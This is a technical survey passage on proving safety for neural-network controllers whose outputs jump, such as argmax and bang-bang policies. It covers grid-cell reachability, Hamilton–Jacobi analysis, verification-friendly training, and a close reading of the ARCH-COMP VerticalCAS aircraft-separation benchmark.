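The undecidability argument does not apply when the number of periods is fixed, just as one can decide whether a program stops within 100 steps by running it for 100 steps. A ReLU network and a linear plant each map a polyhedron to a finite union of polyhedra, and cutting at ties also produces finitely many pieces. After k periods, the exact reachable set at the sampling instants is therefore a finite union of polyhedra, and linear programming can check whether any of them meets the target. Exact cutting with star sets is a practical version of this procedure. For nonlinear plants, tools generally have to use enclosures, which leave some cases unknown.

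A tool could repeat the exact check for one period, then two, then three, and so on. This search will eventually find a bad state if the loop can reach one, but it never ends if the loop is safe. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that such a search is possible for a broad class of plants, including those that switch between several linear modes. The undecidability result also means that no general formula gives the number of periods a tool has to check before it can stop.

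Some loops can still have proofs that cover all future time, typically based on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every control period preserves. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) takes this approach for a car that follows another in a highway simulation. The car's network scores three actions (brake, idle and accelerate), and argmax selects one, with ties going to the action that gives the lowest speed. The paper first proves safety for a general controller that may choose any acceleration within certain conditions, then uses this proof to derive a formula that each of the network's decisions must satisfy. The tool can then check the network one decision at a time, without following a tree of branches.

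## Dividing the state space into cells

Following each action separately produces new sets in every period, and merging them loses precision. A tool can instead fix a collection of small cells in advance, usually boxes that tile the state space, and record which cells the system's state may be in. The record never has more entries than there are cells, no matter how many action sequences lead to them.

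*A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) applies this idea to networks that choose among discrete actions. For each cell, a network verifier finds every action that the controller chooses somewhere in the cell. The method then allows any of those actions at any state in the cell and computes a set that contains every state the plant can reach one period later. Every cell that overlaps this set is a possible successor. Repeating this from the cells that overlap the initial set gives the cells that the loop may occupy after each period.

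This procedure does not require a continuous controller. For an argmax controller, the verifier only has to check whether a given action has the highest score at any state in a cell. The plant then moves under one constant action at a time, as in the branching methods.

### Extra behaviour and the number of cells

In a cell that the switching surface crosses, the method assumes that every state can receive either action, which widens the surface into a band about one cell thick. The method also rounds each enclosure up to whole cells, so a trajectory that enters only a corner of a cell may continue, in the analysis, from anywhere inside it, and this can recur every period. Smaller cells reduce both errors, but the number of cells grows exponentially with dimension. With a hundred divisions per axis, a six-dimensional state space has a trillion cells.

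Julian and Kochenderfer first tried the method on Mountain Car, the hill-climbing problem from the Verisig tests, with three actions (push left, no push, push right). They kept splitting any cell that was its own successor, because the analysis would otherwise allow the car to stay in it forever. The final partition had 341,523 cells. The verifier ReluVal found 344,127 combinations of a cell and a possible action, so at most 2,604 cells, fewer than 1%, allowed more than one action.

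ReluVal took 73 seconds for the whole partition, while Reluplex, an older verifier, took about 16 hours. Random sampling of the network's choices missed one action in one cell, which is enough to invalidate a proof.

The analysis proved that the car reaches the top of the hill from every position and velocity in the allowed range. When Julian and Kochenderfer added an error to the push, the proof held for errors up to 0.25. In simulations where the error always opposed the push, the car still reached the top with errors just under 0.5. Over-approximation accounts for part of this gap, and smaller cells might narrow it.

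The aircraft test used VerticalCAS with an intruder in level flight. Each cell fixes the previous advisory and the number of seconds until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and covers a range of relative altitudes and climb rates. The altitude ranges are narrowest near zero, where collisions occur. This gave 3.65 million cells and, with nine advisories to check in each, 32.8 million queries. Reluplex took 175 processor-hours, or about 0.02 seconds per query. The analysis starts 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, with every relative altitude and climb rate in the covered range, and proves that they are more than 100 feet apart vertically when they lose it.

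This result holds only if the pilot obeys at once and accelerates at no more than a third of gravity. If the acceleration can reach half of gravity, the computed set includes collisions. It also includes collisions if the pilot can respond up to three seconds late, which the method models by allowing any advisory from the last three seconds. For example, a pilot told to descend might first climb past the intruder, then receive an order to climb, and then follow the old order to descend. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the proof by preventing the system from reversing its advice more than once.

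In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) extend the method to HorizontalCAS, a simplified relative of ACAS Xu. Each advisory stands for a range of turn rates, such as 1 to 2 degrees per second for a weak left turn, and the intruder may turn too. They proved the system safe within such limits, but only with the speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second, which removes two dimensions. Bak and Tran report that the analysis still involved 74 million cells and took 227 processor-hours.

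### Proofs over unlimited time

The cells form a finite graph, with an arrow from each cell to every cell that can follow it. To find the reachable cells, a tool starts with the initial cells and keeps adding successors until a pass adds nothing new. With N cells, this takes at most N passes. If the final collection contains no unsafe cell, the loop is safe forever, because no arrow leads out of the collection. The tool must treat any exit from the region the cells cover as a possible violation.

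This search always ends, but it can end without an answer, because a path through the graph to an unsafe cell may not correspond to any real trajectory. This is consistent with Schilling and Zimmermann's proof that no algorithm can decide reachability for every such loop.

The running example is small enough to check by hand. Take the sign rule with a period of 0.1 seconds, and cells that are 0.01 wide in position and 0.1 wide in velocity. Consider all cells whose lower-left corner (p, v) satisfies

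−0.26 ≤ p ≤ 0.25,
−0.26 ≤ p + v ≤ 0.15.

There are 220 of these cells, and 52 of them contain states on both sides of the switching rule. Even if we allow either action anywhere in those 52, every successor of the 220 cells is also one of the 220. A cart that starts at rest between −0.26 and 0.15 will therefore be within 0.26 of the origin at every reading, and its speed will never exceed 0.5, however long the loop runs.

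These limits are loose, but they hold forever, whereas the box calculation described earlier gives a velocity range that widens in every period.

Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, obtain proofs of this kind without a fixed grid. Their controllers choose an action by argmax, and their plants move in discrete steps. The method computes a sequence X₀, X₁, X₂, … in which each set is a union of polyhedra and encloses everything reachable in one step from the set before it. The proof is complete as soon as some set satisfies

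Xₖ ⊆ X₀ ∪ … ∪ Xₖ₋₁

and no set so far contains a bad state. The loop has then returned to states that the analysis already covers, so later steps cannot lead anywhere new.

Each polyhedron has faces in a few fixed directions, which the user chooses as a template. For each possible action and each direction, solving an optimisation problem gives how far the states can extend in that direction after one step. Linear constraints with integer variables describe the ReLU neurons exactly, and one more constraint for each competing action requires that action's score to be no higher than the chosen action's score. The solver therefore considers only states where the controller can choose the chosen action, whereas the cell method would apply that action throughout the cell.

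The choice of directions can decide whether a proof succeeds. In one problem, a car either accelerates or brakes at 1 metre per second squared behind a car that drives at constant speed. Boxes lose information about the gap between the cars, so the analysis reports a possible crash. Octagons bound the gap, but they also bound the distance the cars have travelled, which grows without limit, so no new set falls inside the earlier ones. Bacci and colleagues found an invariant by using a template that bounds the gap and the difference in speed but not absolute position.

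They trained several networks for each problem and allowed 300 seconds per proof:

| Problem | Networks proved safe | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, boxes | 11 of 11 | 40 s |
| Car following, exact readings | 20 of 22 | 171 s |
| Car following, readings off by up to 0.05 | 5 of 22 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.001 s | 4 of 6 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.02 s | 3 of 6 | 174 s |

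A proof can fail because the controller is unsafe, but also because time ran out or the enclosure was too coarse. The third row therefore doesn't establish Bacci and colleagues' conclusion that only a few controllers remain safe when their readings are slightly wrong.

Frequent readings made a similar competition problem harder, but the cart-pole analysis needed only 27 steps on average with steps of 0.001 seconds. It stops when it reaches an invariant, so it does not have to cover a fixed length of time. Six networks are too few to establish a pattern, though. The cart-pole model also replaces the differential equation with fixed time steps, so these proofs do not cover the motion between steps.

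According to *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), this was the first technique for proving that a neural controller keeps a dynamical system safe over unlimited time. Bacci and Parker later used template polyhedra to bound the probability of failure when the controller itself chooses actions at random.

### Working backward from unsafe states

A forward search starts from one initial set. A backward search over the same graph finds every cell from which the loop might reach danger. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give each unsafe cell the value F(c) = 1 and define the value of every other cell by

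F(c) = the largest F(c') among the successors c' of c.

The tool marks the unsafe cells, then marks every cell that has a marked successor, and repeats until no new marks appear. If the loop starts in an unmarked cell, it stays safe forever. A marked cell is inconclusive because the arrows between cells include transitions that the real loop never makes.

Katz and colleagues use both directions of search for an aircraft that must stay on a runway while a network reads images from a camera on its wing. Each image has 128 pixels, so dividing each pixel's brightness into just two ranges would give about 3 × 10³⁸ cells. They therefore trained a second network to generate a runway image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for other variation between images, and connected it to the controller. The cells then only have to cover position and heading, but the proof applies only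 to images that the second network can generate.

Bak and Tran search backward through the ACAS Xu networks without a network verifier. They round the aircraft's state to a grid before passing it to the network, so for a given previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, the controller gives exactly one advisory in each grid cell. They find that advisory by running the network once.

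The search starts from the collision states, where the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. At a constant turn rate, the aircraft model is linear, so the algorithm can compute exactly where a polytope of states was one second earlier. It runs the networks on every rounded state in that earlier polytope and keeps only the parts where the advisory matches the turn. If no parts remain, no path leads to this piece of the collision set. If the search reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path from a permitted start to a collision. A successful proof therefore holds for any length of time, although it checks for collisions only once per second.

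Bak and Tran first divided the full collision set into 1,267,200 pieces, using steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The search usually found a path to a collision in less than a minute. When they replayed such encounters with the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one of them, the protected aircraft was already moving clear of a faster intruder's path when the system turned it back.

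Random simulation found far fewer of the extreme cases than the backward search did. In encounters at equal altitude, 1.5 million simulations produced about 17 collisions on average. Even in 150 million simulations, the protected aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second in a collision, while the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the protected aircraft's speed is restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a large server. It does not apply to the original networks, because rounding can change the advisory near a switching surface. At speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the rounded system was unsafe, and with finer rounding they eventually found a real collision at 964 feet per second.

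Bak and Tran also analysed the larger ACAS Xu networks at the two fixed speeds from the HorizontalCAS study. This took 61 seconds, compared with 227 processor-hours, but the faster proof assumes exact turn rates and an intruder that flies straight, and it covers only a controller that rounds its input.

### Cells without a control period

Shorter control periods usually improve control, but they can make a cell-based proof fail. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, show this on the runway problem with a grid of 128 by 128 cells. With one reading per second, they could prove for 90% of the cells that the aircraft stays on the runway. The share fell to 76% with ten readings per second and to zero with a hundred.

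Much of this error comes from rounding to whole cells. In a hundredth of a second, the aircraft moves 5 centimetres and its heading barely changes, while a cell is at least about 16 centimetres wide. After rounding, the aircraft can reach the next cell in position while staying in the same cell in heading. When this repeats every period, the analysis can show an aircraft leaving the runway when it would actually have turned back.

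To avoid this, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues let the network act continuously and round to cells only once per time step. For each cell, they simulate some trajectories, draw a somewhat larger region around them and fit a linear function to the network's output there. They add an error range to cover the difference between the linear function and the network's output, then use CORA to enclose the motion. If the enclosure leaves the region, they enlarge the region and try again. They found 84% of the cells safe.

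The proof is incomplete, however, because it requires the linear function plus its error range to contain the network's output everywhere in the region, and this has not been verified. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried to check it with two leading network verifiers, which returned no result for about 80% of the cells, even though one of them had up to 12 hours per query. In a few cells, the verifiers found outputs about 5% beyond the allowed range. Widening the ranges by 10% reduced the safe share only to 83%, but repeating the check with the wider ranges did no better.

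The steering command in this problem is continuous. If it were bang-bang, the half-jump limit would apply to the error range in every region that the switching surface crosses, so the enclosures there would be much wider. The method could still be sound, and it would also cover sliding because it lets the input vary freely within the error range.

### Hamilton–Jacobi verification

Hamilton–Jacobi methods also cover the state space with a grid, but they compute a number at each grid point instead of a list of successors. Let l(x) be a function that is zero or negative exactly at the unsafe states, such as the distance to an obstacle. The value V(x, t) is the lowest l that any possible disturbance can cause between time t and the end of the analysis, starting from x. A state is safe if its value is positive.

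Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, apply this to a fixed controller π that reads the state with an error e. The value satisfies

min{∂V/∂t + H, l(x) − V} = 0, with V = l at the final time,

where H is the smallest value of ∇V · f(x, π(x + e), d) over all allowed errors e and disturbances d. A solver starts at the final time and works backward.

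Lin and colleagues place no continuity condition on the controller. If its structure is simple enough, they compute H exactly. Otherwise, they find a range containing every command the controller could give at x under any allowed reading error, and minimise over that range. This can only lower V, so it can make a safe state look unsafe but not the reverse. For a bang-bang controller near its switching surface, the range runs from one extreme action to the other. If the plant is linear in u, the minimum lies at one of the extremes, so including the intermediate actions loses no precision.

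The grid is a bigger problem than the jump in the controller's output. The command ranges are computed for individual grid points, so a switching surface can pass between two points without affecting either range, unless the reading error is large enough to cover the gap between them. In one test, a network steers a rover with its lights off around obstacles, and the allowed reading error grows from zero. The heading error takes about 1.6 seconds to reach half the distance between neighbouring grid points. That network is continuous, but a rigorous analysis of a bang-bang network would have to bound the command over whole cells.

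The solver only approximates V. It estimates the gradient from differences between neighbouring points, and where V is steep or jumps, it can smooth away an unsafe region. V can jump if both actions push away from the switching surface, because trajectories that start very close together then separate. A safety proof would need a bound on the solver's error, or at least a margin large enough to cover it, before a small positive value of V could count as safe.

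In a comparison on a simplified rover problem, the set-based tool NNV 2.0 computed unsafe regions 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as those of Lin and colleagues. It took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while their method took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor. Part of the difference in size comes from NNV's lower precision, because it enclosed the states in a new box at every step. But NNV's sets are meant to be guaranteed to contain the motion, and a grid solution without an error bound doesn't provide that guarantee.

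The analysis covers a fixed length of time, five seconds in the rover test, and its grid grows exponentially with dimension. With 100 points along each of three state axes and one time axis, the rover problem already has 100 million points. Lin and colleagues suggest learned methods for larger systems. A neural network can represent V without a grid, but training makes it accurate only where training tested it. Someone would have to verify the value network as well as the controller before its positive values could prove anything.

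## Changing the controller so that it can be verified

The methods so far take the controller as given. Its designers can also change it by smoothing out the jump in its output, training a network that is easier to analyse, or restricting when the action may switch. A proof about the changed controller covers the original only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

### Replacing the step with a smooth function

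In the running example, one could replace u = −sign(N(x)) with u = −tanh(kN(x)), which most tools accept. A larger k brings the new controller closer to the original but makes tanh harder to enclose.

A property can hold for the substitute controller but fail for the original. Suppose the control period is 0.1 seconds and the cart starts at rest at x1 = 0.1. Under the substitute with k = 10, the cart's speed is below 0.02 after two seconds and keeps falling. Under the bang-bang controller, the cart never settles. Its velocity changes by 0.1 in every period, so its speed is at least 0.05 at at least one of any two successive readings.

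To carry a proof over, one can write the original controller as the substitute plus a disturbance d:

−sign(N) = −tanh(kN) + d, with |d| = 1 − tanh(k|N|).

If a property holds for the tanh controller under every disturbance of this size, it also holds for the bang-bang controller. With k = 100, the disturbance is below 0.005 wherever |N| is more than 0.03. On the switching line it is 1, half the gap between the two actions and the smallest value the half-jump bound allows. A separately trained substitute can be worse because its output will probably change sign in a slightly different place, and between the two switching surfaces the controllers can differ by almost the full gap of 2.

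How much this matters depends on how long the loop stays near the switching line. If the cart crosses the line at a speed of 2, N changes by at least 0.095 per period, so at most one reading falls within 0.03 of the line. The large disturbance then acts for only one period and changes the velocity by at most 0.1. But a cart slower than 1 can be close to the line at consecutive readings, with a disturbance as strong as the controller's output each time. The same difficulty then arises as when the tool encloses the sign function directly.

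Installing the tanh controller on the machine avoids the transfer problem, and the loss in performance can be small (about 4% more time steps in Shamass's minimum-time test). However, the actuator has to accept intermediate values, which a relay cannot.

The spacecraft-docking problem in the 2026 competition involves a milder change. According to Sasaki and colleagues, its designers followed an earlier training procedure but replaced hard clipping of the actions with "soft tanh clipping". Hard clipping to the range from −1 to 1 leaves z unchanged inside the range and otherwise returns the nearest limit. It is continuous, and a few ReLU neurons can compute it exactly:

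clip(z) = −1 + max(0, z + 1) − max(0, z − 1).

Replacing clip(z) with tanh(z) removed two kinks but no jump, since clip(z) is already continuous. The two functions differ by up to 0.24, so a proof for one would not automatically cover the other.

The problem remained hard with soft clipping. CORA and JuliaReach both returned "unknown", and JuliaReach found a proof only after the range of initial velocities was halved. The spacecraft's speed must stay below 0.2 + 0.002054 times its distance from the target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit. The margin is also very small. At the closest starting position, the initial speed can be 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so the proof fails if the enclosure is even slightly loose.

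### Training for small output sets

Designers can also keep a continuous output and train the network to be less sensitive to its input. Huang and colleagues did this by penalising the network's Lipschitz constant. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) instead penalises the size of the network's output set.

Their method trains two networks, an actor that chooses the action and a critic that estimates future reward. At each step, it surrounds the observed state with a box of radius ε and passes the box through the actor as a zonotope. The result encloses every action the actor could choose if the reading were off by up to ε. The plant receives the action at the centre. For the critic, the quantity to minimise is

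½(c − y)² + (η/ε) · ln(width),

where c is the centre of the critic's output set, y is the target value and η sets the strength of the penalty. The first term makes the estimate accurate, and the second pulls the edges of the set towards its centre. The actor's training combines the usual search for higher reward with a similar penalty on the width of its action set.

Because the width is measured on the computed enclosure rather than the true output set, training also favours networks for which the zonotope calculation is precise. Wendl and colleagues report that their agents could be verified with input errors up to nine times as large as those for agents from standard training.

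The competition's navigation problem, with its standard and set-trained networks, tests this idea. A robot starts at rest in a square 0.2 wide, must avoid an obstacle for six seconds, and must then be in a goal region. The 2026 results were:

| Tool | Standard network | Set-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s, with repeated splitting | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 subsets | 22 s, 25 subsets |
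| JuliaReach | not verified | 7.6 s |
| immrax (continuous feedback) | no result listed | 33 s, 225 subsets |

The set-trained network was easier to verify for every tool that reported on both networks, but the gain varied widely. CORA ran about 180 times faster on it, and CROWN-Reach six times faster. With only one network of each kind, it is hard to know how much of the gain comes from lower sensitivity, since the two robots may also leave different amounts of room around the obstacle.

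*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) compares an ordinary network with one trained on adversarial examples, which are individual inputs altered to cause large errors. CORA's enclosure stayed much closer to the target trajectory for the adversarially trained network. Here too the cause is uncertain, because the difference may partly reflect how well each network had learned its task.

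Both navigation networks end in tanh, so their outputs are continuous, and the results don't show whether set-based training would help with a bang-bang output. With a bang-bang output, the method cannot just penalise the width of the action set, because that width does not shrink gradually as the weights change. It could penalise the width of the score N's range instead, but dividing the last layer's weights and constant by 100 would make that range 100 times narrower without changing N's sign, and therefore without changing the controller. A useful penalty would have to compare the width of N's range with the range's distance from zero. Set-based training might still help if it produced a simpler switching surface or scores that tools could bound more tightly, but the competition has not tested this.

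### Making the controller constant on known cells

Cell-based methods normally have to find out which actions a network can choose in each cell. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by training a network whose input is the lower and upper limits of the cell containing the state, rather than the state itself. The network therefore gives exactly one action per cell, whatever its weights are, and a tool can find that action by running the network once. The controller's output still jumps, but only at cell boundaries, whose positions are known.

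In the running example, the proof over unlimited time used 220 cells, 52 of which contained states on both sides of the switching line. If the controller instead applied its rule to the lower-left corner of the current cell, all 52 cells would get the action +1, and the switching line would become a staircase. The earlier proof allowed either action in those cells, so it covers this controller too. A tool could ignore the successors under −1 in those cells, which might allow tighter limits.

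The tool Trainify alternates between training and verification. After each round of training, it builds a cell graph like those described earlier, enclosing each cell's successors in a box, and checks the graph for properties such as "the car always reaches the hilltop eventually". If a property fails, Trainify splits the cells where it fails, but only along the coordinates that appear in the property, and resumes training. Some failures may occur because the boxes are too large, but Trainify splits those cells too.

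One of the six test problems is a true bang-bang case, a cart-pole whose controller pushes with a force of +1 or −1. The cart must stay within 2.4 of the centre, and the pole must not fall, for a fixed number of time steps. Trainify proved this for a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. A conventionally trained network earned the same reward of 500, but simulations found 12 violations. Verification took an average of 3,266 seconds per round, the longest of any property in the study.

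Jin and colleagues proved all 16 combinations of network and property that they tried, while Verisig 2.0 proved 8 of 16 for conventionally trained networks. This comparison understates Verisig 2.0's ability, because it did not support the property in six of the other eight cases, and simulations showed that the property was false in the remaining two. The cell-based networks performed about as well as conventional ones. Their average reward was higher in four of ten comparisons, equal in four and lower in two.

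Trainify's proofs apply to plants that move in discrete steps. The tool also computes the boxes with SciPy, a numerical library whose optimisers can miss the true maximum, so the boxes are not guaranteed the way a Taylor-model enclosure is.

Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022), in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, address both limitations. They build the cells into the network as an extra first layer. If a coordinate x starts at L and its cells have width d, one neuron in this layer computes the lower end of the current cell,

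L + d · ⌊(x − L)/d⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. Another neuron computes the upper end. Rounding has zero slope almost everywhere, which would normally obstruct training. Here it causes no trouble, because it comes before all the adjustable weights and training never needs its slope.

The tool BBReach cuts each box of states along the cell boundaries, runs the network once for each piece to get a constant action, and encloses the plant's motion under that action with a Taylor model. It then merges neighbouring boxes to limit their number. The cell boundaries are parallel to the axes, so each piece is again a box and the cut itself loses no precision, unlike a cut along a slanted switching surface.

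Tian and colleagues tested BBReach on 28 networks across seven problems with two to six state coordinates, and it verified all 28 networks. They also trained conventional networks of the same sizes. Polar, a tool that encloses networks with Taylor models, verified 24 of these. Verisig 2.0 could not handle the 14 that used ReLU, and it verified 11 of the other 14.

BBReach's running time depends little on the network's size. On a car-following problem with a tanh network of four hidden layers and 100 neurons in each, it took 15 seconds on one processor core, compared with 677 seconds for Polar and 2,617 for Verisig 2.0. It can be slower than Polar on small networks. For a cart with a rotating weight and a ReLU network with three layers of 20 neurons, BBReach took 125 seconds on one core and Polar took 30.

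These times show that designers can train a controller that is easier to verify. They do not show that BBReach could verify an existing network faster, because they are for different controllers. The 28 controllers are not bang-bang, since the action in a cell can take any value in the allowed range. But they can jump at every cell boundary, so they may have many more jumps than a bang-bang controller. BBReach can handle these jumps because it has the location of each jump and the action on each side.

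Unlike Bak and Tran's proof, for which they rounded the inputs of networks that were already trained, a proof for a network trained and installed with its rounding layer covers the controller that runs. It still assumes exact sensor readings. Near a cell boundary, a small sensor error can make the controller take the neighbouring cell's action, so a proof for an imperfect sensor would have to allow both actions. Jin and colleagues tested noisy readings only in simulation, where moderate noise reduced their controllers' reward less than that of conventional networks.

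The controller cannot switch inside a cell, so smaller cells allow finer control. They also make verification take much longer, and in the worst case the number of sets grows exponentially. Tian and colleagues suggest using larger cells with a linear control law on each, and mention their own related work on piecewise-linear controllers.

Other methods also combine training with verification:

- *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (2021) first computes which cells are safe for a wheeled robot, then trains the networks and adjusts their weights to meet the safety conditions. In one workspace, training and adjustment took 695 seconds.
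- *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) trains a controller together with a certificate, a function of the state whose properties imply that the loop is safe and reaches its goal. The verifier Marabou searches for states that violate the certificate's conditions, and training continues with extra samples around them until Marabou finds none.
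- *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) uses verification results to guide training. It reports needing far fewer training steps than Trainify on most tasks, but acknowledges that Trainify's verification should be faster because it treats the network as a black box.

### Limiting how often the controller switches

With hysteresis, the controller in the running example could switch to −1 only when N reaches h and to +1 only when N falls to −h, keeping its current action in between.

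In continuous time, this removes sliding. While the cart is slower than 1, N changes at a rate of at most 2, so at least h seconds pass between switches. An automaton with one mode per action then cannot switch endlessly without time advancing. However, the cart never comes to rest. With h = 0.1, it settles into a cycle in which its speed reaches 0.1 and the controller switches every 0.2 seconds. Halving h halves this speed but doubles the switching rate.

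Under sample-and-hold, the action can already change only once per period, and hysteresis only moves the jump from N = 0 to the two thresholds. The main benefit is less branching. This reduction is easy to calculate for a minimum dwell time, which requires the controller to keep each new action for at least a fixed time. With two actions and 20 periods, there are 1,048,576 possible sequences, but only 212 if each new action must last at least five periods.

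The dwell time also makes control coarser. With a period of 0.1 seconds, the cart's velocity would change by at least 0.5 between switches, so its speed would repeatedly reach at least 0.25. The controller also could not respond to a new danger for up to half a second, and reacting late is risky, as in the example of Jiang's thermostat.

Both rules give the controller memory, which becomes part of the state a tool must analyse. With hysteresis, the controller must record the current action, which would double the 220 cells of the earlier proof to 440. A dwell time of five periods also requires a counter, which could raise the number of cells to 2,200. If the network was trained without the rule, its designers may need to retrain it with the current action as an extra input.

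Collision-avoidance systems such as VerticalCAS already store the previous advisory, so a switching rule can require less extra memory in these systems. Julian and Kochenderfer use such a rule, which allows only one reversal, but their model assumes level flight, so they did not test what harm the limit could do if the intruder climbed or descended after the first reversal.

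## What the competition benchmarks test and leave out

Much of the evidence on how well reachability tools handle neural-network controllers comes from the yearly ARCH-COMP competition, which accompanies a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. Its category for neural-network controllers began in 2019 with three tools and five problems. In 2026, four tools attempted twelve problems. The participants choose the problems in an online forum, and the organisers do not rank the tools. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of problems involved compromises that may favour some tools.

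The tools have improved a great deal since 2019, when the average tool verified fewer than two of the five problems, as Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024) recall in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*. In 2026, CORA alone reached a verdict on 21 of 23 instances (some problems have several), although one of its proofs covers only a reduced initial set. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues reused the twelve problems of 2024 in 2025, and the organisers kept them again in 2026 because several remain open. Between 2025 and 2026 the verdicts hardly changed, and the tools mainly got faster. JuliaReach's time on a double pendulum, for example, fell from 40 minutes to 14.

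Eleven of the twelve problems have continuous controllers. In 2024, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues listed four activation functions for the whole set (ReLU, linear, sigmoid and tanh). All four are continuous, as are the ReLU variants they were considering for later years. The exception is VerticalCAS, whose controller output can jump because it applies an argmax to the outputs of its networks, a step that a list of activation functions doesn't include.

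### The VerticalCAS problem

VerticalCAS gives a pilot one of nine advisories every second. It uses nine ReLU networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network has five hidden layers of 20 neurons. Its inputs are the intruder's altitude relative to the aircraft (h), the aircraft's climb rate (v) and the number of seconds until the two lose horizontal separation (τ). It has one output for each advisory, and the advisory with the highest output becomes the next one.

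An advisory leaves the pilot some freedom. With g = 32.2 feet per second squared, the permitted accelerations are:

| Advisory | Vertical acceleration |
|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | −g/8, 0 or g/8 |
| Do not climb; descend at 1,500 | −g/3, −7g/24 or −g/4 |
| Do not descend; climb at 1,500 | g/4, 7g/24 or g/3 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 or to 2,500 | −g/3 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 or to 2,500 | g/3 |

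If an advisory other than clear of conflict stays the same and the climb rate already complies with it, the acceleration is zero. With acceleration a, the state one second later is

h(k+1) = h(k) − v(k) − a/2,
v(k+1) = v(k) + a,
τ(k+1) = τ(k) − 1.

The published description contains two errors that matter for implementation. The 2026 equations add 1 to τ, but the accompanying text describes τ as decreasing, and the 2021 equations subtract 1. The description also gives the rates of 1,500 and 2,500 in feet per second, which would be faster than sound. The intended unit is almost certainly feet per minute, which makes 1,500 equal to 25 feet per second. In a tool that used the printed unit, the pilot would never count as complying with an order to climb at 1,500, so the aircraft would keep accelerating.

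At the start, the aircraft is between 129 and 133 feet above the intruder and descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The last advisory was clear of conflict, and τ is 25. The property requires a vertical separation of more than 100 feet at each of the next ten readings, for every acceleration the pilot may choose.

Some tools cannot efficiently handle every acceleration the pilot might choose, so the organisers let them fix one strategy. The pilot always takes either the middle acceleration or the worst one, which brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. Four descent rates and two strategies make eight instances.

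In 2026, CORA and CROWN-Reach each verified the same three of the eight instances and falsified the other five. JuliaReach ran only the four middle-acceleration instances and agreed with the other two tools on all of them. Every analysis took less than half a second. CORA and JuliaReach do not support discrete time or several controllers in one loop, so their developers wrote custom code for this problem. The fourth tool, immrax, has no listed result.

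### Why the proofs never cross a switching surface

One can reproduce all eight verdicts without running a network. Suppose that the first advisory is to climb or to stop descending, and that the pilot then accelerates upwards at a constant rate a until the descent has stopped. After k seconds,

h(k) = h(0) − k·v(0) − k²a/2.

For an aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder, the smallest separation in feet at any reading is:

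| Descent rate at the start | a = g/4 (worst) | a = 7g/24 (middle) | a = g/3 (strongest allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | 106.1, verified | 108.8, verified | 111.5 |
| 22.5 | 97.7, falsified | 102.8, verified | 105.5 |
| 25.5 | 88.7, falsified | 94.8, falsified | 99.5 |
| 28.5 | 79.4, falsified | 85.8, falsified | 91.8 |

The tools verified every instance whose smallest separation is above 100 feet and falsified the others. The assumption about the first advisory must hold in the three verified instances. If the pilot did not accelerate upwards in the first second, an aircraft starting 129 feet above the intruder would be within 100 feet of its altitude after two seconds, whatever the networks advised next.

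For the two fastest descents, the last column is also below 100, so even the strongest climb that any advisory allows, started immediately, violates the limit from some initial altitudes. Four of the five falsified instances are therefore false for every possible controller, and falsifying them does not test the networks. Only the fifth, the worst-case instance at 22.5 feet per second, depends on the advisory, since an immediate acceleration of g/3 would have kept the aircraft 105.5 feet apart.

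The three proofs don't test the jump either. According to Sasaki and colleagues, CROWN-Reach bounds the network's outputs at each step and checks that only one advisory is possible. Its proofs therefore never follow a set of states across a switching surface. The check is easy to pass because the initial set is a range of altitudes only 4 feet wide, with a single climb rate, τ and previous advisory. If every state in the range gets the same advisory and the same acceleration at each step, the controller behaves like a fixed schedule of accelerations on these states. The whole range then moves by the same amount and is still exactly 4 feet wide after ten seconds.

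The full property, which allows every choice open to the pilot, would be a better test. With up to three accelerations in each of ten seconds, there are as many as 59,049 sequences. Different choices lead to different climb rates, which may lead to different advisories, so a tool might have to follow several branches. The full property is false for the three faster descents, because a violation under one strategy is enough to falsify it. At 19.5 feet per second, the proofs for the two strategies do not prove the full property, because a real pilot can mix accelerations. The worst strategy does not cover these mixtures, because it picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer at each step, and a choice that looks milder now could lead to a worse advisory later.

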